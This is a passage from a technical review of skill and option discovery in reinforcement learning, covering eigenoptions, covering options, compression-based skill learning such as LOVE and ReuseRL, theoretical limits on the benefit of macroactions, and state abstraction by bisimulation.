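Their method raises λ₂ by adding connections to the graph. It finds the states with the highest and lowest entries in the eigenvector for λ₂ and creates two covering options, one in each direction between them. Each option can start only in one of these states and ends only in the other. The method then treats the two options as a new connection in the graph, recomputes the eigenvector and repeats.

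In the two-room domain, states 1 and 2 tie for the highest entry and states 5 and 6 for the lowest, so the method might join states 1 and 5 with an option. This raises λ₂ from 0.205 to 0.423. A random walk from state 1 then needs 16.2 decisions on average to visit every state, down from 20.8. But each use of the option takes three steps, so the average number of single steps falls only to 19.7.

The method lowers the bound on cover time because the cover time itself is hard to reduce directly. Adding a connection can lengthen the cover time, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Finding the set of connections that raises λ₂ the most is NP-hard, so Jinnai and colleagues add connections greedily, one pair of options at a time.

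In a four-room grid, eight covering options reduced the expected cover time from 1,094.8 to 672.0, while eight eigenoptions reduced it to 695.9. In a comparison of how fast agents learned in six domains, including a taxi problem and the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, covering options did at least as well as eigenoptions in all of them. However, the comparison was kept simple by using a version of eigenoptions that could start in only one state, which removed one of the main differences between the two methods.

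### Where an option may start

Machado, Barreto and colleagues compared eigenoptions and covering options again in four rooms, this time letting eigenoptions start almost anywhere. With only a few options, eigenoptions gave a much longer average diffusion time because they created sinks, places the agent kept being drawn back to. Once there were enough options to beat single moves, eigenoptions did better than the same number of covering options. When measured by the median instead of the average, a single covering option was already enough to shorten the trip between states, since an option that starts in one place can do little harm elsewhere.

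They then tested two hybrids to separate the effects of the design choices, using covering options that could start anywhere and eigenoptions that could start in only one state. Options with many starting states eventually gave shorter diffusion times, but they hurt exploration more when there were only a few options. Using many eigenvectors at once also worked better than repeatedly using the leading one.

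Diffusion time ignores the length of an option, so Machado, Barreto and colleagues also tested how fast agents learned to reach a goal. The agents used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. They explored 5 per cent of the time, choosing at random among single moves and options, and learned values only for the single moves. Each of the ten tasks had a random start and goal and ran for 50 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. As few as four eigenoptions sped up learning, while covering options didn't improve it in any of the tasks. The researchers suspect that the agents rarely used covering options, because an agent has to be in exactly the right state and then happen to pick the option.

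Much of the difference between the two methods' results comes from the designer's rule for where an option may start. What the agent knows about the connections can't explain the difference, because both methods begin with the same leading eigenvector.

### Working from a partial map

The options in those comparisons came from a complete graph, which an agent could have only after exploring the whole environment. When Machado, Barreto and colleagues had the agent estimate the successor representation from its own random wandering, eigenoptions worked nearly as well as before, but covering options made the average diffusion time much longer. The agent seldom tried its latest covering option, so its new data looked like the old data, and the next round of the cycle produced a similar option.

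Their answer was a hybrid called covering eigenoptions. It adds one option per round, taken from the leading eigenvector, and lets it start almost anywhere. Several details deal with the gaps in the agent's map:

- The agent keeps all its past data and refines its representation in every round.
- It uses only one of the eigenvector's two directions, the one that leads towards places it has seldom visited. The other would take it back to where it has spent most of its time.
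- It learns the option's policy from recorded transitions, because the internal reward has no value for states it has never seen.
- It chooses an option only 5 per cent of the time, since each one lasts much longer than a single move.

The test used four rooms and episodes of 100 steps that always began in the top right corner, so the agent could not visit every state in one episode. Over 100 runs, the agent with options needed an average of 2,301 steps to visit every state, while a random walk needed an average of 27,032. The slowest run with options took 5,793 steps.

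Adding options also gives the agent more to choose from. A domain can have up to twice as many eigenoptions as states, and the four rooms have more than 100. The agent has to learn a policy for each, and if it chooses among them at random, it rarely uses any particular one.

Machado, Barreto and colleagues recommend keeping the set of eigenoptions small and combining them with a method called the option keyboard. If the agent knows how well each stored policy does under each eigenoption's internal reward, it can calculate how well each policy would do under any weighted sum of those rewards. In every state, it then takes the action with the highest calculated value under any stored policy. The resulting policy does at least as well on the combined reward as each of the stored policies, without further learning.

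In the two-room domain, adding the eigenvector that separates the rooms to the one that is highest at the door gives (0, 0, 1.92, 0.74, −2, −2). The highest entry is at state 3, so the combined option leads to the left side of the door. On their own, the first eigenvector's option leads to the corners of the left room, and the second's leads to whichever side of the door is nearer.

### Learning options from images

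*Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (Klissarov and Machado, 2023) compared covering eigenoptions with stronger exploration methods than a random walk, and extended the eigenoptions to neural networks. In the extended method, deep covering eigenoptions, one network learns the Laplacian eigenvectors, and others learn the options and the values of single moves. The usual rule for stopping an option depends on accurate values, which these networks can't supply, so every option instead has a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each step.

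They used three domains: nine rooms, a maze made of one long winding corridor, and a small Rubik's cube with two squares along each edge. A random action replaced the agent's choice 15 per cent of the time. The competing methods were:

- ordinary random exploration;
- a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, based on exact visit counts that an agent would not normally have;
- εz-greedy, which repeats a random action for a random length of time;
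- random network distillation, which rewards the agent for observations that a network predicts badly;
- DIAYN, which learns a set of skills that lead to recognisably different states.

Over 30 runs per domain, deep covering eigenoptions earned reward at least as quickly as visit counts and random network distillation, even counting the time spent learning the options. Their lead was largest in the winding maze, where an agent has to keep going in one direction for a long time. The Rubik's cube result covers only positions within five moves of the solution, and the agent had to store its action values in a table because the neural network learned nothing with any of the exploration methods.

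A second version learned the representation, the options and the task together and did about as well. Klissarov and Machado then changed the nine rooms partway through training. In one test they moved the start and the goal. In another they also closed most of the hallways, which should be especially hard for options based on the domain's connections. In both tests, the agent with options recovered faster than the others. Some of its old options were still useful, and it kept updating its map. A bonus for unfamiliar states adapts less easily because it depends on where the agent has already been.

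Connectivity can also involve more than walls and doors. In one domain with a locked exit and a key in another room, an agent following the leading eigenvector picked up the key and then crossed back. Taking the key is the only way to reach a new set of situations, so it works like a doorway in the graph.

Deep covering eigenoptions were the only method that earned reward consistently in two first-person, three-dimensional tasks. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to fetch a key before it scores any points, they reached 2,500 points within a few million steps. Klissarov and Machado note that random network distillation had passed that score by 200 million steps in its original test, and that they lacked the resources to run their own method for that long.

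Useful options also came earlier in the order than before. In 2017, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling extracted 1,024 options from the memory of Atari games and had to look through all of them. Option 445 for *Freeway* scored 28 points, close to the best learning agents of the time, without ever using the game's reward. In Klissarov and Machado's *Montezuma's Revenge* agent, by contrast, the first eigenvectors already pointed to places on the way to the key.

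### Options as choices in their own right

In most of these experiments, options only affect where the agent goes while exploring. They could also help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier choices led to a reward. If two options take the agent to a goal that would otherwise require forty single moves, it has to pass the reward's value back through only two decisions instead of forty.

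Kotamreddy and Machado (2025), in *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, tested this by having the agent learn a value for each option, so that it could choose options when trying to earn reward as well as when exploring. The agent also updates an option's value whenever it makes a move that the option would have made in that state. They gave agents six precomputed eigenoptions in four rooms or 24 in nine rooms, and ran each method 100 times. In nearly all start and goal arrangements, agents that learned option values reached the goal faster than agents that used eigenoptions only to explore. They also did better than agents that learned values for bottleneck options.

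That result still mixes two benefits. To isolate credit assignment, Kotamreddy and Machado trained agents that could take only single moves but still updated the option values, then let them use the options in a test after each episode. Agents with eigenoptions improved sooner than agents with bottleneck options, but sometimes kept to a roundabout route for longer because eigenoptions can overshoot the goal. In the two-room domain, when an agent travels from state 1 to state 4, an option through the door ends at the goal, while an eigenoption continues to state 5 or 6.

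Agents had more trouble when they had to discover the options during learning. In four rooms, agents that learned option values still did better than agents that only explored with options. In nine rooms, they did slightly better in the median run but much worse in a few runs. Overrating an option may take an agent several rooms away, while overrating a single move loses only a step. In one bad run, the agent got close to the goal early on but kept choosing options and never took enough single steps to reach it.

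With images as input, most of the advantage disappeared. Learning option values helped a little in the nine-room environment and not at all in the four-room one, even though the options still came from exact tables. When neural networks also learned the options, the agents performed about the same as those that used options only to explore.

Kotamreddy and Machado attribute part of this to their rule of stopping every option after ten steps, which they adopted because a constant chance of stopping made learning slow and erratic. An agent that reaches an option's destination early has to keep following the option, and may walk into a wall or in circles until the ten steps are up.

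Lintunen and Machado got further with Wayfarer, their Atari agent, which also learns values for both options and single moves. Because its features keep changing, a value learned for an option may soon be out of date. Wayfarer therefore records its choice of an option only for the first step, and the rest of the option's run as single moves. It thus keeps what it learned from a successful run even if the option later leads somewhere else. Wayfarer seems to use options mostly at the edge of what it has explored and to switch to single moves as a region becomes familiar.

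Among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, Wayfarer achieved the best results so far on ten especially difficult Atari games, with the largest gains in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Learning option values can therefore work with images, but Wayfarer differs from Kotamreddy and Machado's agent in too many ways to tell which change improved the results.

### Adding reward to the map

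All of these options ignore the domain's reward, so an agent can learn them before it has found any reward. But the agent may then spend its time visiting remote places that don't matter, or pass through places it should avoid.

Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in four grid domains. Each step cost 1 point, or 20 on certain red tiles, and the shortest route to the goal crossed red tiles. They replaced the successor representation with the default representation, which Piray and Daw had introduced in neuroscience:

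$$\mathbf{Z}(s, s') = \sum_{\tau} \Pr(\tau)\, \exp\!\big(r(\tau)/c\big)$$

The sum runs over every route τ from *s* to *s′*. Pr(τ) is the probability that the agent takes the route under a default policy, *r*(τ) is the total reward along it, and the constant *c* sets how strongly reward counts. The successor representation has the same form, except that it discounts each route by its number of steps. Here, crossing one red tile reduces a route's weight as much as taking twenty ordinary steps, so states on opposite sides of a red strip end up far apart.

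Tse and colleagues used the leading eigenvector of this representation in the same cycle as covering eigenoptions. The resulting agent avoided red tiles better but visited slightly fewer states, because it sometimes took long detours around them. It also learned more quickly to earn reward. Agents with ordinary covering eigenoptions often reached the goal across the red tiles, so Q-learning learned that poor route first.

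If every state has the same negative reward, the two representations have the same eigenvectors. Options built purely from connectivity are therefore the special case where rewards are equal, much as they were for betweenness. When rewards differ between states, an agent on the same graph can form different options.

The exponentials of large penalties are so small that they can make the calculation unstable, and Tse and colleagues tested the method only in domains small enough for a table. The agent also loses some flexibility, because it can reuse the default representation only when the reward changes are limited to the final states, whereas the successor representation stays valid when the reward changes in any state.

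Another approach keeps the map unchanged and adds reward when the agent learns the option. Kotamreddy and Machado describe a 2017 method by Liu and colleagues that trains each option on a mixture of the eigenvector's internal reward and the domain's reward. It learned much faster than option-critic, which learns its options from the domain's reward alone. A third approach gives more weight to novelty. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) describes a recent method that does this for Atari and other games with sparse rewards.

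## Skills that shorten the description of behaviour

Eigenoptions come from a map of the domain, but an agent can also find skills by examining what it has already done. If the solutions to several tasks contain the same sequence of actions, the agent can store that sequence once under a name and write the name wherever the sequence occurs, which shortens the record of its behaviour. This approach measures simplicity by description length, which Solway and colleagues also used to define the best hierarchy.

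A two-part description consists of a model and the data written with the help of that model:

$$L(\text{total}) = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model})$$

Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, the best model is the one that minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with it. For skills, the model is a list of names with their definitions, and the data are the agent's solutions written with those names. A long list of skills makes the solutions short but adds to the length of the model.

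### When a name pays for itself

Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right (U, D, L, R) and has solved six tasks. Let M stand for the sequence R R U R, which might take the agent through a gap in a wall.

```
U R R U R U   ->   U M U
U R R U R D   ->   U M D
D R R U R U   ->   D M U
D R R U R D   ->   D M D
L R R U R U   ->   L M U
D R R U R R   ->   D M R
```

A choice among four actions takes 2 bits, so the 36 moves on the left take 72 bits. Each of the 18 symbols on the right is a choice among five, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, so together they take 41.8 bits. Defining M takes 8 bits for its four actions and, if no name can stand for more than four actions, another 2 bits for its length. The total is 51.8 bits, about 20 fewer than without M.

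Adding the name M takes 10 bits for its definition and makes every remaining symbol 0.32 bits longer, even in solutions that never use M. If M occurred in only three of six routes of this length, the total would be 72.7 bits, slightly more than without it. If it occurred in four, the total would be 65.7 bits.

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use this code for language-model agents in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, though their version also includes the parts that are the same either way. Finding the best list of names is NP-hard, so their program builds the list greedily. It proposes the most common pair of neighbouring names as a new name and accepts it only if the total description length falls. On small artificial problems, this came within 0.14 per cent of the best list an exhaustive search could find under the same rules.

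### Tasks that share actions

*Finding Structure in Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1994) applied description length to an agent with several tasks in one domain. In its algorithm, SKILLS, a skill is a policy that several tasks share over part of the domain. If each stored action takes one byte, an agent with a separate policy for each task needs one byte per state per task. Where two tasks share a skill, the agent stores only one byte per state for both.

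Sharing forces both tasks to take the same action, which may be a poor one for either of them. SKILLS therefore minimises

$$E = \text{performance loss} + \eta \times \text{description length}$$

where η sets how much performance the agent will give up to save a byte.

Thrun and Schwartz tested this in a three-room grid with four tasks, each running from one corner to the opposite corner. Every move carried a penalty of 1, and η was 1.2. When two tasks share a skill, extending it to one more state saves one byte, so the extension is worthwhile if the two tasks together lose less than 1.2 there. After 30,000 training steps on each task, an agent with two skills had learned one that led to the left door and one that led to the right door, each used in two tasks. The skills stopped at the doors because the two tasks required moves in opposite directions on the other side.

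The skills ended at the doors because of how the four tasks overlapped, although the algorithm never searched a graph for bottlenecks. A different set of tasks in the same rooms could have produced skills that ended elsewhere. The number of skills also affected what the agent learned. With six, it learned four skills for leaving the corners, each used in three tasks, and two for crossing between the doors.

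SKILLS took up to ten times as long to find useful skills as an agent takes to learn nearly optimal policies, because it can't evaluate a shared action until it has good estimates of each action's value. Klissarov and colleagues consider the central question about any discovered hierarchy to be whether its benefits justify the time spent finding it. Thrun and Schwartz expected their skills to help with new tasks but did not test this. They also fixed the number of skills in advance and left it out of the description length.

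Each of their skills is also tied to particular states, so an agent that learns to climb one staircase can't use the same skill on another. A macroaction can be used anywhere. In *A Compression-Inspired Framework for Macro Discovery*, Garcia, da Silva and Thomas (2017) used LZW, a standard file-compression algorithm, to find macroactions. Their agent first learns to solve a few training tasks well, and LZW then processes the actions it took. The algorithm starts with a codebook of single actions. It extends the current string until it reaches one that isn't in the codebook, adds that string, and starts again from that string's last action. In the first route above, it would add "U R" and then "R U". Longer entries can appear only after shorter ones recur.

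The compression algorithm LZW adds a string the first time it occurs, without checking whether naming it shortens the overall description, so it can produce thousands of candidate macroactions. To limit the agent's choices, Garcia and colleagues score each candidate by its expected reward across states and tasks, then keep a varied set of high scorers. Agents with these macroactions learned new, related tasks faster.

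### Learning Options via Compression

*Learning Options via Compression* (LOVE; Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trains neural networks to divide recorded solutions into skills that, unlike macroactions, respond to the state.

Earlier neural methods looked for skills that would make the recorded actions as probable as possible. That goal leaves too many possibilities open. An agent can reproduce every recording perfectly with one skill for each whole recording, or with skills that last a single step, and neither set helps much with a new task. LOVE adds a measure of compression, in four steps:

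1. One network decides at each step whether the current skill ends. When it does, a second network, which sees the whole recording, chooses the next skill from a fixed number of possibilities. A third chooses actions from the current state and skill.
2. The first and third networks can reproduce a recording from the list of skills in the order of their use. The message therefore needs to contain only that list.
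3. The best code gives short codewords to common skills. A skill that makes up a fraction *p*(*z*) of all uses takes −log *p*(*z*) bits.
4. Training minimises the average length of the message, on condition that the skills still reproduce the recordings well enough.

The average length works out as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = n_s \, H(z)$$

where *nₛ* is the average number of skills in a recording and *H*(*z*) is the entropy of the skills, the average number of bits needed to name one. Longer skills reduce *nₛ*, and reusing a few skills often reduces *H*(*z*).

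Jiang and colleagues first tested the objective on sequences of coloured frames made from three repeating patterns. They compared LOVE with VTA, an earlier method that uses the same model but maximises only the likelihood of the data. Both reproduced the frames about equally well, but LOVE placed the boundaries between patterns more accurately, with an F1 score of 0.91 against 0.82. (F1 combines the share of proposed boundaries that are right with the share of true boundaries found.) LOVE's average message was 6.34 nats long (a nat is about 1.44 bits), close to the 6.32 of the ideal division, while VTA's was 7.58. In a few runs, LOVE's messages were shorter than the ideal because it reproduced the frames imperfectly.

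The main experiment used a ten-by-ten grid with walls and six objects. The networks learned from 2,000 recordings of an agent picking up three objects in a given order. The recordings contained neither the rewards nor the list of objects to collect. LOVE learned skills for going to an object and picking it up, and its boundaries scored 0.92. VTA and another likelihood method, DDO, learned skills that lasted a single step, and both scored 0.32. LOVE required every skill to last at least three steps during training, so Jiang and colleagues also trained VTA and DDO with that rule, which raised their scores only to 0.35 and 0.36.

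When agents had to collect five objects and received a reward only at the end, the agent with LOVE's skills earned high rewards and every other agent earned none. With a reward for each correct object, DDO with the minimum length eventually solved the task but needed more than eight times as many steps as LOVE. On new tasks with three objects, it did about as well as LOVE. DDO's skills moved the agent towards objects and then stopped at seemingly random places, which was apparently enough for exploration. In a three-dimensional version with images as input, LOVE again learned much faster than the others.

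LOVE and VTA used the same recordings and the same model, so the pressure to compress is the likely reason their networks formed different skills. But the recordings all came from tasks that consisted of fetching objects, and without that shared pattern there would have been little for LOVE to find.

### The cost of the skills themselves

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that LOVE directly minimises only the length of the message, *L*(data | model), and not the length of the skills' description, *L*(model). The complexity of a neural network is difficult to measure, so they rely instead on the tendency of such networks to learn simple solutions.

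The table gives LOVE's measure for three ways of dividing the six routes, all of which reproduce them exactly.

| Skills | Skills per route | Bits per skill | Message per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 6 | 1.55 | 9.3 bits |
| Single actions and M | 3 | 2.02 | 6.1 bits |
| One skill for each whole route | 1 | 2.58 | 2.6 bits |

Memorising every route gives the shortest message, but this is one of the useless solutions the objective is supposed to prevent. A full two-part description rules it out, because defining those six skills would alone take 72 bits, as many as the original routes. In practice, limiting the number of skills should help, since a few skills can't memorise 2,000 recordings one by one.

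*Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reports that on harder tasks, an agent trained with LOVE's objective may still treat an entire recording as one skill. The paper's method, LAST, first uses the language model GPT-4 to divide each recording into segments of one to five actions. The learner can merge these segments but not split them. LAST uses a cap on the number of skills in place of the length of the model, and adds the pressure to compress only after a period of ordinary training.

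LAST succeeded on 43 per cent of new tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, against 37 per cent for LOVE. On short household tasks in the simulator ALFRED, LAST succeeded on 52 per cent and LOVE on 47 per cent. Fu and colleagues also let agents practise six longer household tasks, and only versions of LAST ever succeeded on the three longest, which took about 200 steps. The version without the compression term did worse than full LAST but better than the other methods. Much of LAST's advantage therefore came from something other than compression.

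### A limit on what skills can gain

Skills that give the shortest description of behaviour may not help an agent learn faster. In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) calculate how much skills can help in domains where an action always has the same result in a given state and only reaching a goal is rewarded. A solution to a state is a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal.

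They separate two kinds of difficulty. Learning difficulty concerns an agent that already has enough experience and has to work out what to do:

$$J_{\text{learn}} = |A| \times \bar{d}$$

|*A*| is the number of actions, and *d̄* is the average length of the shortest solution, weighted by how much each starting state matters. The formula multiplies the two because news of the reward moves back by one action in each pass through the experience, and each pass must cover every action in every state. With four actions and an average solution of ten moves, the difficulty is 40. Adding one macroaction gives the agent five actions, so the average solution must fall below eight for learning to become easier.

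Exploration difficulty applies to an agent that hasn't found the goal yet. It is the average of −log *q*(*s*), where *q*(*s*) is the chance that an agent choosing at random gets from state *s* to the goal before its attempt ends. If a skill raises that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 from every state, exploration difficulty falls by a third.

Their third quantity, incompressibility, measures how little repetition the solutions contain. Apart from terms that deal with where a solution ends, it is

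$$\text{IC} \approx \frac{H(p)}{\bar{d}\,\log |A|}$$

Incompressibility is the number of bits needed to specify the agent's starting state, divided by the number needed to write out the solution action by action. With four possible actions and solutions of ten moves, writing out a solution takes 20 bits. If the agent may start in any of 1,024 equally likely states, specifying the state takes 10 bits, so the incompressibility is about 0.5. A value near 1 means that no code can be much shorter than a list of the actions.

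The main results assume that no sequence of actions solves two different states. The Rubik's cube meets this condition because every turn is reversible. In such a domain, if macroactions increase the number of actions from |*A*| to |*A*₊|, the new learning difficulty satisfies

$$\frac{J_{\text{learn}}^{+}}{J_{\text{learn}}} \;\ge\; \frac{|A_+|\,\log |A|}{|A|\,\log |A_+|}\;\text{IC}$$

Li and colleagues then prove that adding macroactions always makes learning from experience harder, whatever they are and however many the agent has, if

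$$1 - \text{IC} \;\le\; \frac{1}{|A|+1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\ln |A|}\right)$$

With four basic actions, the right-hand side is 0.2 × (1 − 0.721), or about 0.056, so the result applies once incompressibility reaches about 0.944. For a single macroaction, the fraction in the earlier inequality is 1.077, and multiplying it by 0.944 gives 1.017, so learning becomes at least 1.7 per cent harder. With two macroactions, it becomes at least 9.6 per cent harder. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary, since the earlier inequality already gives a ratio above 1 when incompressibility exceeds 0.929.

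The reason is much the same as in the example with M. A new macroaction adds a choice in every state, including those where it is useless, and in a domain with almost no repetition it can't shorten enough solutions to make up for the extra choices.

Options can shorten the description of behaviour more than macroactions can. The option "walk until you reach a wall" can stand for three steps in one place and seven in another, so several states can share one solution. For such skills, Li and colleagues replace *H*(*p*) with the entropy left after merging states that have the same solution. In the extreme case, one skill solves every state, nothing remains to encode, and the learning difficulty falls to |*A*| + 1. But their analysis assumes the skills already exist and doesn't count what it takes to learn or store them. LOVE doesn't count this either, and Li and colleagues show that minimising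 this version of incompressibility is approximately the same as minimising LOVE's objective.

For exploration with macroactions, the corresponding limit is a version of IC without the fraction that grows with the number of actions. This limit never exceeds 1, so it can't rule out an improvement. Li and colleagues also prove that in some highly incompressible domains, a suitable set of skills makes exploration easier even though it makes learning from experience harder. An additional skill always gives the agent more experience to work through, but it can help a random explorer if it raises the chance of reaching the goal. They conclude that skills are better suited to exploration than to learning from existing experience. But they also construct domains where any macroaction makes exploration harder. In these domains, the solutions are spread out much like random sequences of actions.

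### Four environments with 31 sets of macroactions each

Li and colleagues tested the theory in two grid worlds and two puzzles. The grid worlds were Cliff Walking, where the agent always starts in the same corner, and CompILE2, a version of LOVE's grid world with two objects to collect. The puzzles were the 8-puzzle, a sliding puzzle with eight tiles, and a Rubik's cube with two squares along each edge. Each environment had 31 sets of macroactions. One came from LEMMA, an algorithm that uses a description-length objective, five were variations on LEMMA's choices, and 25 were random.

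Li and colleagues trained four learning algorithms with each set of skills. A weighted combination of the two difficulties predicted fairly well how much experience the agents needed. Most correlations were about 0.7 or higher, though the lowest was 0.40, and the weights were chosen to give the highest correlation. For all four algorithms, the best of the 31 sets in each environment tended to help less when the environment was more incompressible.

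A further test used options learned by LOVE instead of macroactions:

| Environment | Incompressibility | Experience needed with options, relative to none |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
| CompILE2 | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| 8-puzzle | 0.52 | 0.64 ± 0.19 |
| Rubik's cube | 0.81 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |

The difference between the grid worlds and the puzzles is very large, but the two puzzles differ by an amount well within the margin of error. Four environments are also few to base a general rule on. Li and colleagues counted any run in which options failed to help as a ratio of 1, so the table can't show whether options ever did harm.

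The cube is the only one of the four that strictly meets the assumption behind the inequality for macroactions. It has three basic actions and an incompressibility of 0.807, so a single macroaction could reduce its learning difficulty by at most 15 per cent, and a larger set could reduce it by even less. LEMMA chose no macroactions for the cube.

A preference for short descriptions therefore helps only if the solutions already contain repetition, because the preference can't create it. Compressibility is a property of the domain, and it depends on the goal and where the agent starts as well as on the connections. Cliff Walking has an incompressibility of zero because the agent has only one route to learn. If the agent could start from any square, the same grid would be less compressible.

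### Reuse in language-model agents

Xu and colleagues made description length part of the reward. Their method, ReuseRL, trains language models on text-based tasks. Hand-written rules translate each action into one of a few basic skills, such as "explore" or "take". After each round of training, the program uses the greedy procedure described earlier to build a list of names from the successful attempts. It then subtracts a penalty from the reward for each successful attempt, proportional to the number of names needed to write the attempt out. If the list contained only the basic skills, this would be an ordinary penalty for long solutions.

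They compared the two penalties with standard reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates in per cent on unfamiliar household scenes, cooking from recipes, and an arithmetic puzzle:

| Training | Household | Cooking | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 79.9 | 75.0 | 68.5 |
| Penalty for length | 91.8 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| Penalty for description length | 93.3 | 81.7 | 80.4 |

In the household scenes, almost all of the gain came from making solutions shorter. Penalising description length instead added another 1.5 points, or two scenes out of 134. The two penalties differed much more clearly on the cooking tasks. Agents with the plain length penalty often cooked ingredients that were already cooked, which burned them and ended the attempt. The description-length penalty favours sequences that recur in successful attempts, and agents trained with it seldom made this mistake.

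Xu and colleagues also tested whether the repetition had to be meaningful. In the arithmetic puzzle, they assigned actions to basic skills at random and left everything else unchanged. The success rate fell from 80.4 to 75.2 per cent, lower than with the plain length penalty. They expect the advantage to disappear in the same way in domains where successful solutions share little structure, which is consistent with the theory of Li and colleagues.

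Frequent patterns can also crowd out rare ones. ReuseRL normally keeps a store of past successes, and in the cooking tasks most of these came from easy recipes. The names therefore suited easy recipes, and the agent solved 9.0 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 18.5 per cent without the store. But in the arithmetic puzzle, removing the store eliminated nearly all the benefit of the method.

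*SkillZip* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shortens "skills", the written instructions that a language-model agent keeps for itself and extends after each success or failure. In the paper's tests, the agent's instructions grew to about five times their original length in five rounds, partly because the agent repeated the same advice. SkillZip gives a repeated procedure a name if the definition and all the references to it are together shorter than the separate copies. Unlike ReuseRL, it must also preserve every requirement it finds in the text, however rarely that requirement applies. It copies ambiguous passages word for word.

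SkillZip shortened the instructions by 31 per cent on average. Across three models and three sets of tasks, the average score was 0.577 with the shortened instructions and 0.570 with the originals, though the score fell in four of the nine combinations. The main benefit is therefore less text for the agent to read each time. In a test with 16 rounds of revision, the instructions grew to between 2.5 and 3.7 times their original length without compression, and to between 1.6 and 1.9 times with compression from the first round. When compression began only in the eighth round, they never became that short.

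## Grouping states under a limit on information

A list of named skills shortens the record of what an agent does. An agent can also save memory by keeping only a few bits about its current state, but if it cannot tell two states apart, it may choose an action that suits only one of them. The oldest methods avoid this by merging states only when doing so does not make the agent's choice of action worse.

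### Merging states without loss

Model reduction, also called bisimulation, merges two states *s* and *u* only if they meet two conditions for every action *a*. The action must earn the same reward in both states, and it must be equally likely to lead from either state into any given group *C*:

$$R(s,a) = R(u,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in C} T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} T(s' \mid u,a)$$

This definition is circular, since one needs the groups to check the conditions for forming them. Programs get around this by starting with large groups and splitting them until the conditions hold.

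Suppose that entering state 5 of the two-room domain earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. The actions are "go to 1" through "go to 6", and an impossible move leaves the agent where it is.

1. "Go to 5" earns a reward only from states 4 and 6, so the states split into {4, 6} and {1, 2, 3, 5}.
2. "Go to 3" takes the agent out of the group {4, 6} from state 4 but not from state 6, so these two separate. "Go to 4" takes the agent into that group from state 3 but not from 1, 2 or 5, so state 3 separates as well.
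3. The agent can now reach the group {3} from states 1 and 2 but not from state 5, where the attempt has ended, so state 5 separates.

States 1 and 2 stay together because each action leads from both of them into the same group. The result is five groups for six states, which is only a small reduction. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes bisimulation as one of the strictest forms of state abstraction, and extends it to agents with skills by comparing the outcomes of skills instead of single actions.

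Abel sets out four looser conditions from a 2006 paper by Li, Walsh and Littman. Two states may share a group if:

- every action has the same value in both, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards;
- every action has the same value in both, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards;
- both have the same best action and the same optimal value;
- both have the same best action.

Each condition in the list is looser than the one before it. With γ = 0.9, states 4 and 6 both have an optimal value of 1, and "go to 5" is the best action in both. The third condition therefore merges them, but the second does not, because "go to 3" is worth 0.81 in state 4, where it takes the agent farther from the goal, and 0.9 in state 6, where it does nothing. Under the last condition, the best policy still exists, but an agent that solves the reduced problem may not find it.

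### When no two states are exactly alike

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact conditions are of little use in domains where every situation is slightly different, so they allow some difference between the states in a group. If the optimal action values of grouped states differ by at most ε, and no reward exceeds *R*max, the best policy for the groups loses at most 2ε*R*max/(1 − γ)² in value, where γ is the discount factor. This guarantee is weak, since with γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of 2 out of a possible 10.

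A tolerance also makes groups ambiguous. If three states have values of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the middle one is within 0.01 of both others, but the other two are 0.02 apart. Abel avoids this by dividing the scale of values into fixed bands and merging states whose action values fall in the same bands. The groups are then easy to compute, though there may be more of them.

A grouping that permits good behaviour can still make that behaviour hard to learn. Abel gives the example of three states in a row, where the agent can move left, move right or stay, and staying in the last state earns by far the largest reward. The first two states have similar action values, so an approximate method may merge them. R-Max, a learning algorithm that tries every action in a state several times before it uses its estimates, might cycle through left, right and stay. An agent that starts in the first state would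 then only move back and forth between the first two states. R-Max therefore estimates that no action leaves the merged group, and the agent never collects the large reward.

Abel also tested several groupings in a grid of four rooms with about 200 states. Merging states with similar action values left about 150 groups and made little difference to learning. Merging all the states in each room, as their connections would suggest, "devastated" learning. An agent that knows only which room it is in has to follow the same rule everywhere in that room, so it can't head for a doorway from every part of it. The options in earlier sections avoid this problem because the agent uses the regions to choose its destinations and still sees its exact state on the way.

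A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no test of model reduction with a distance. For two state-action pairs,

$$d\big((s,a),(u,b)\big) = |R(s,a) - R(u,b)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T(\cdot \mid u,b)\big)$$

The first term compares immediate rewards. In the second, *W* is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The distance moved is measured with *d*, so differences many steps ahead also count, with a discount. The standard distance between two states is the largest *d* over all actions, with the same action taken in both states, and it is zero exactly when model reduction would merge them.

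In the two-room example, states 1 and 2 are at distance 0. States 4 and 6 are at distance 1.63, even though they have the same optimal value. Most of that distance comes from the action "go to 3", which an agent heading for state 5 would never choose. The metric takes every action into account, including bad ones, so it can greatly overstate how much merging two states would reduce a competent agent's performance.

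### How much to discard and what to keep

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study communication, deals with compression that loses some information. Applied to states, it looks for the abstraction that minimises

$$I(S; \bar S) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[d(S, \bar S)\big]$$
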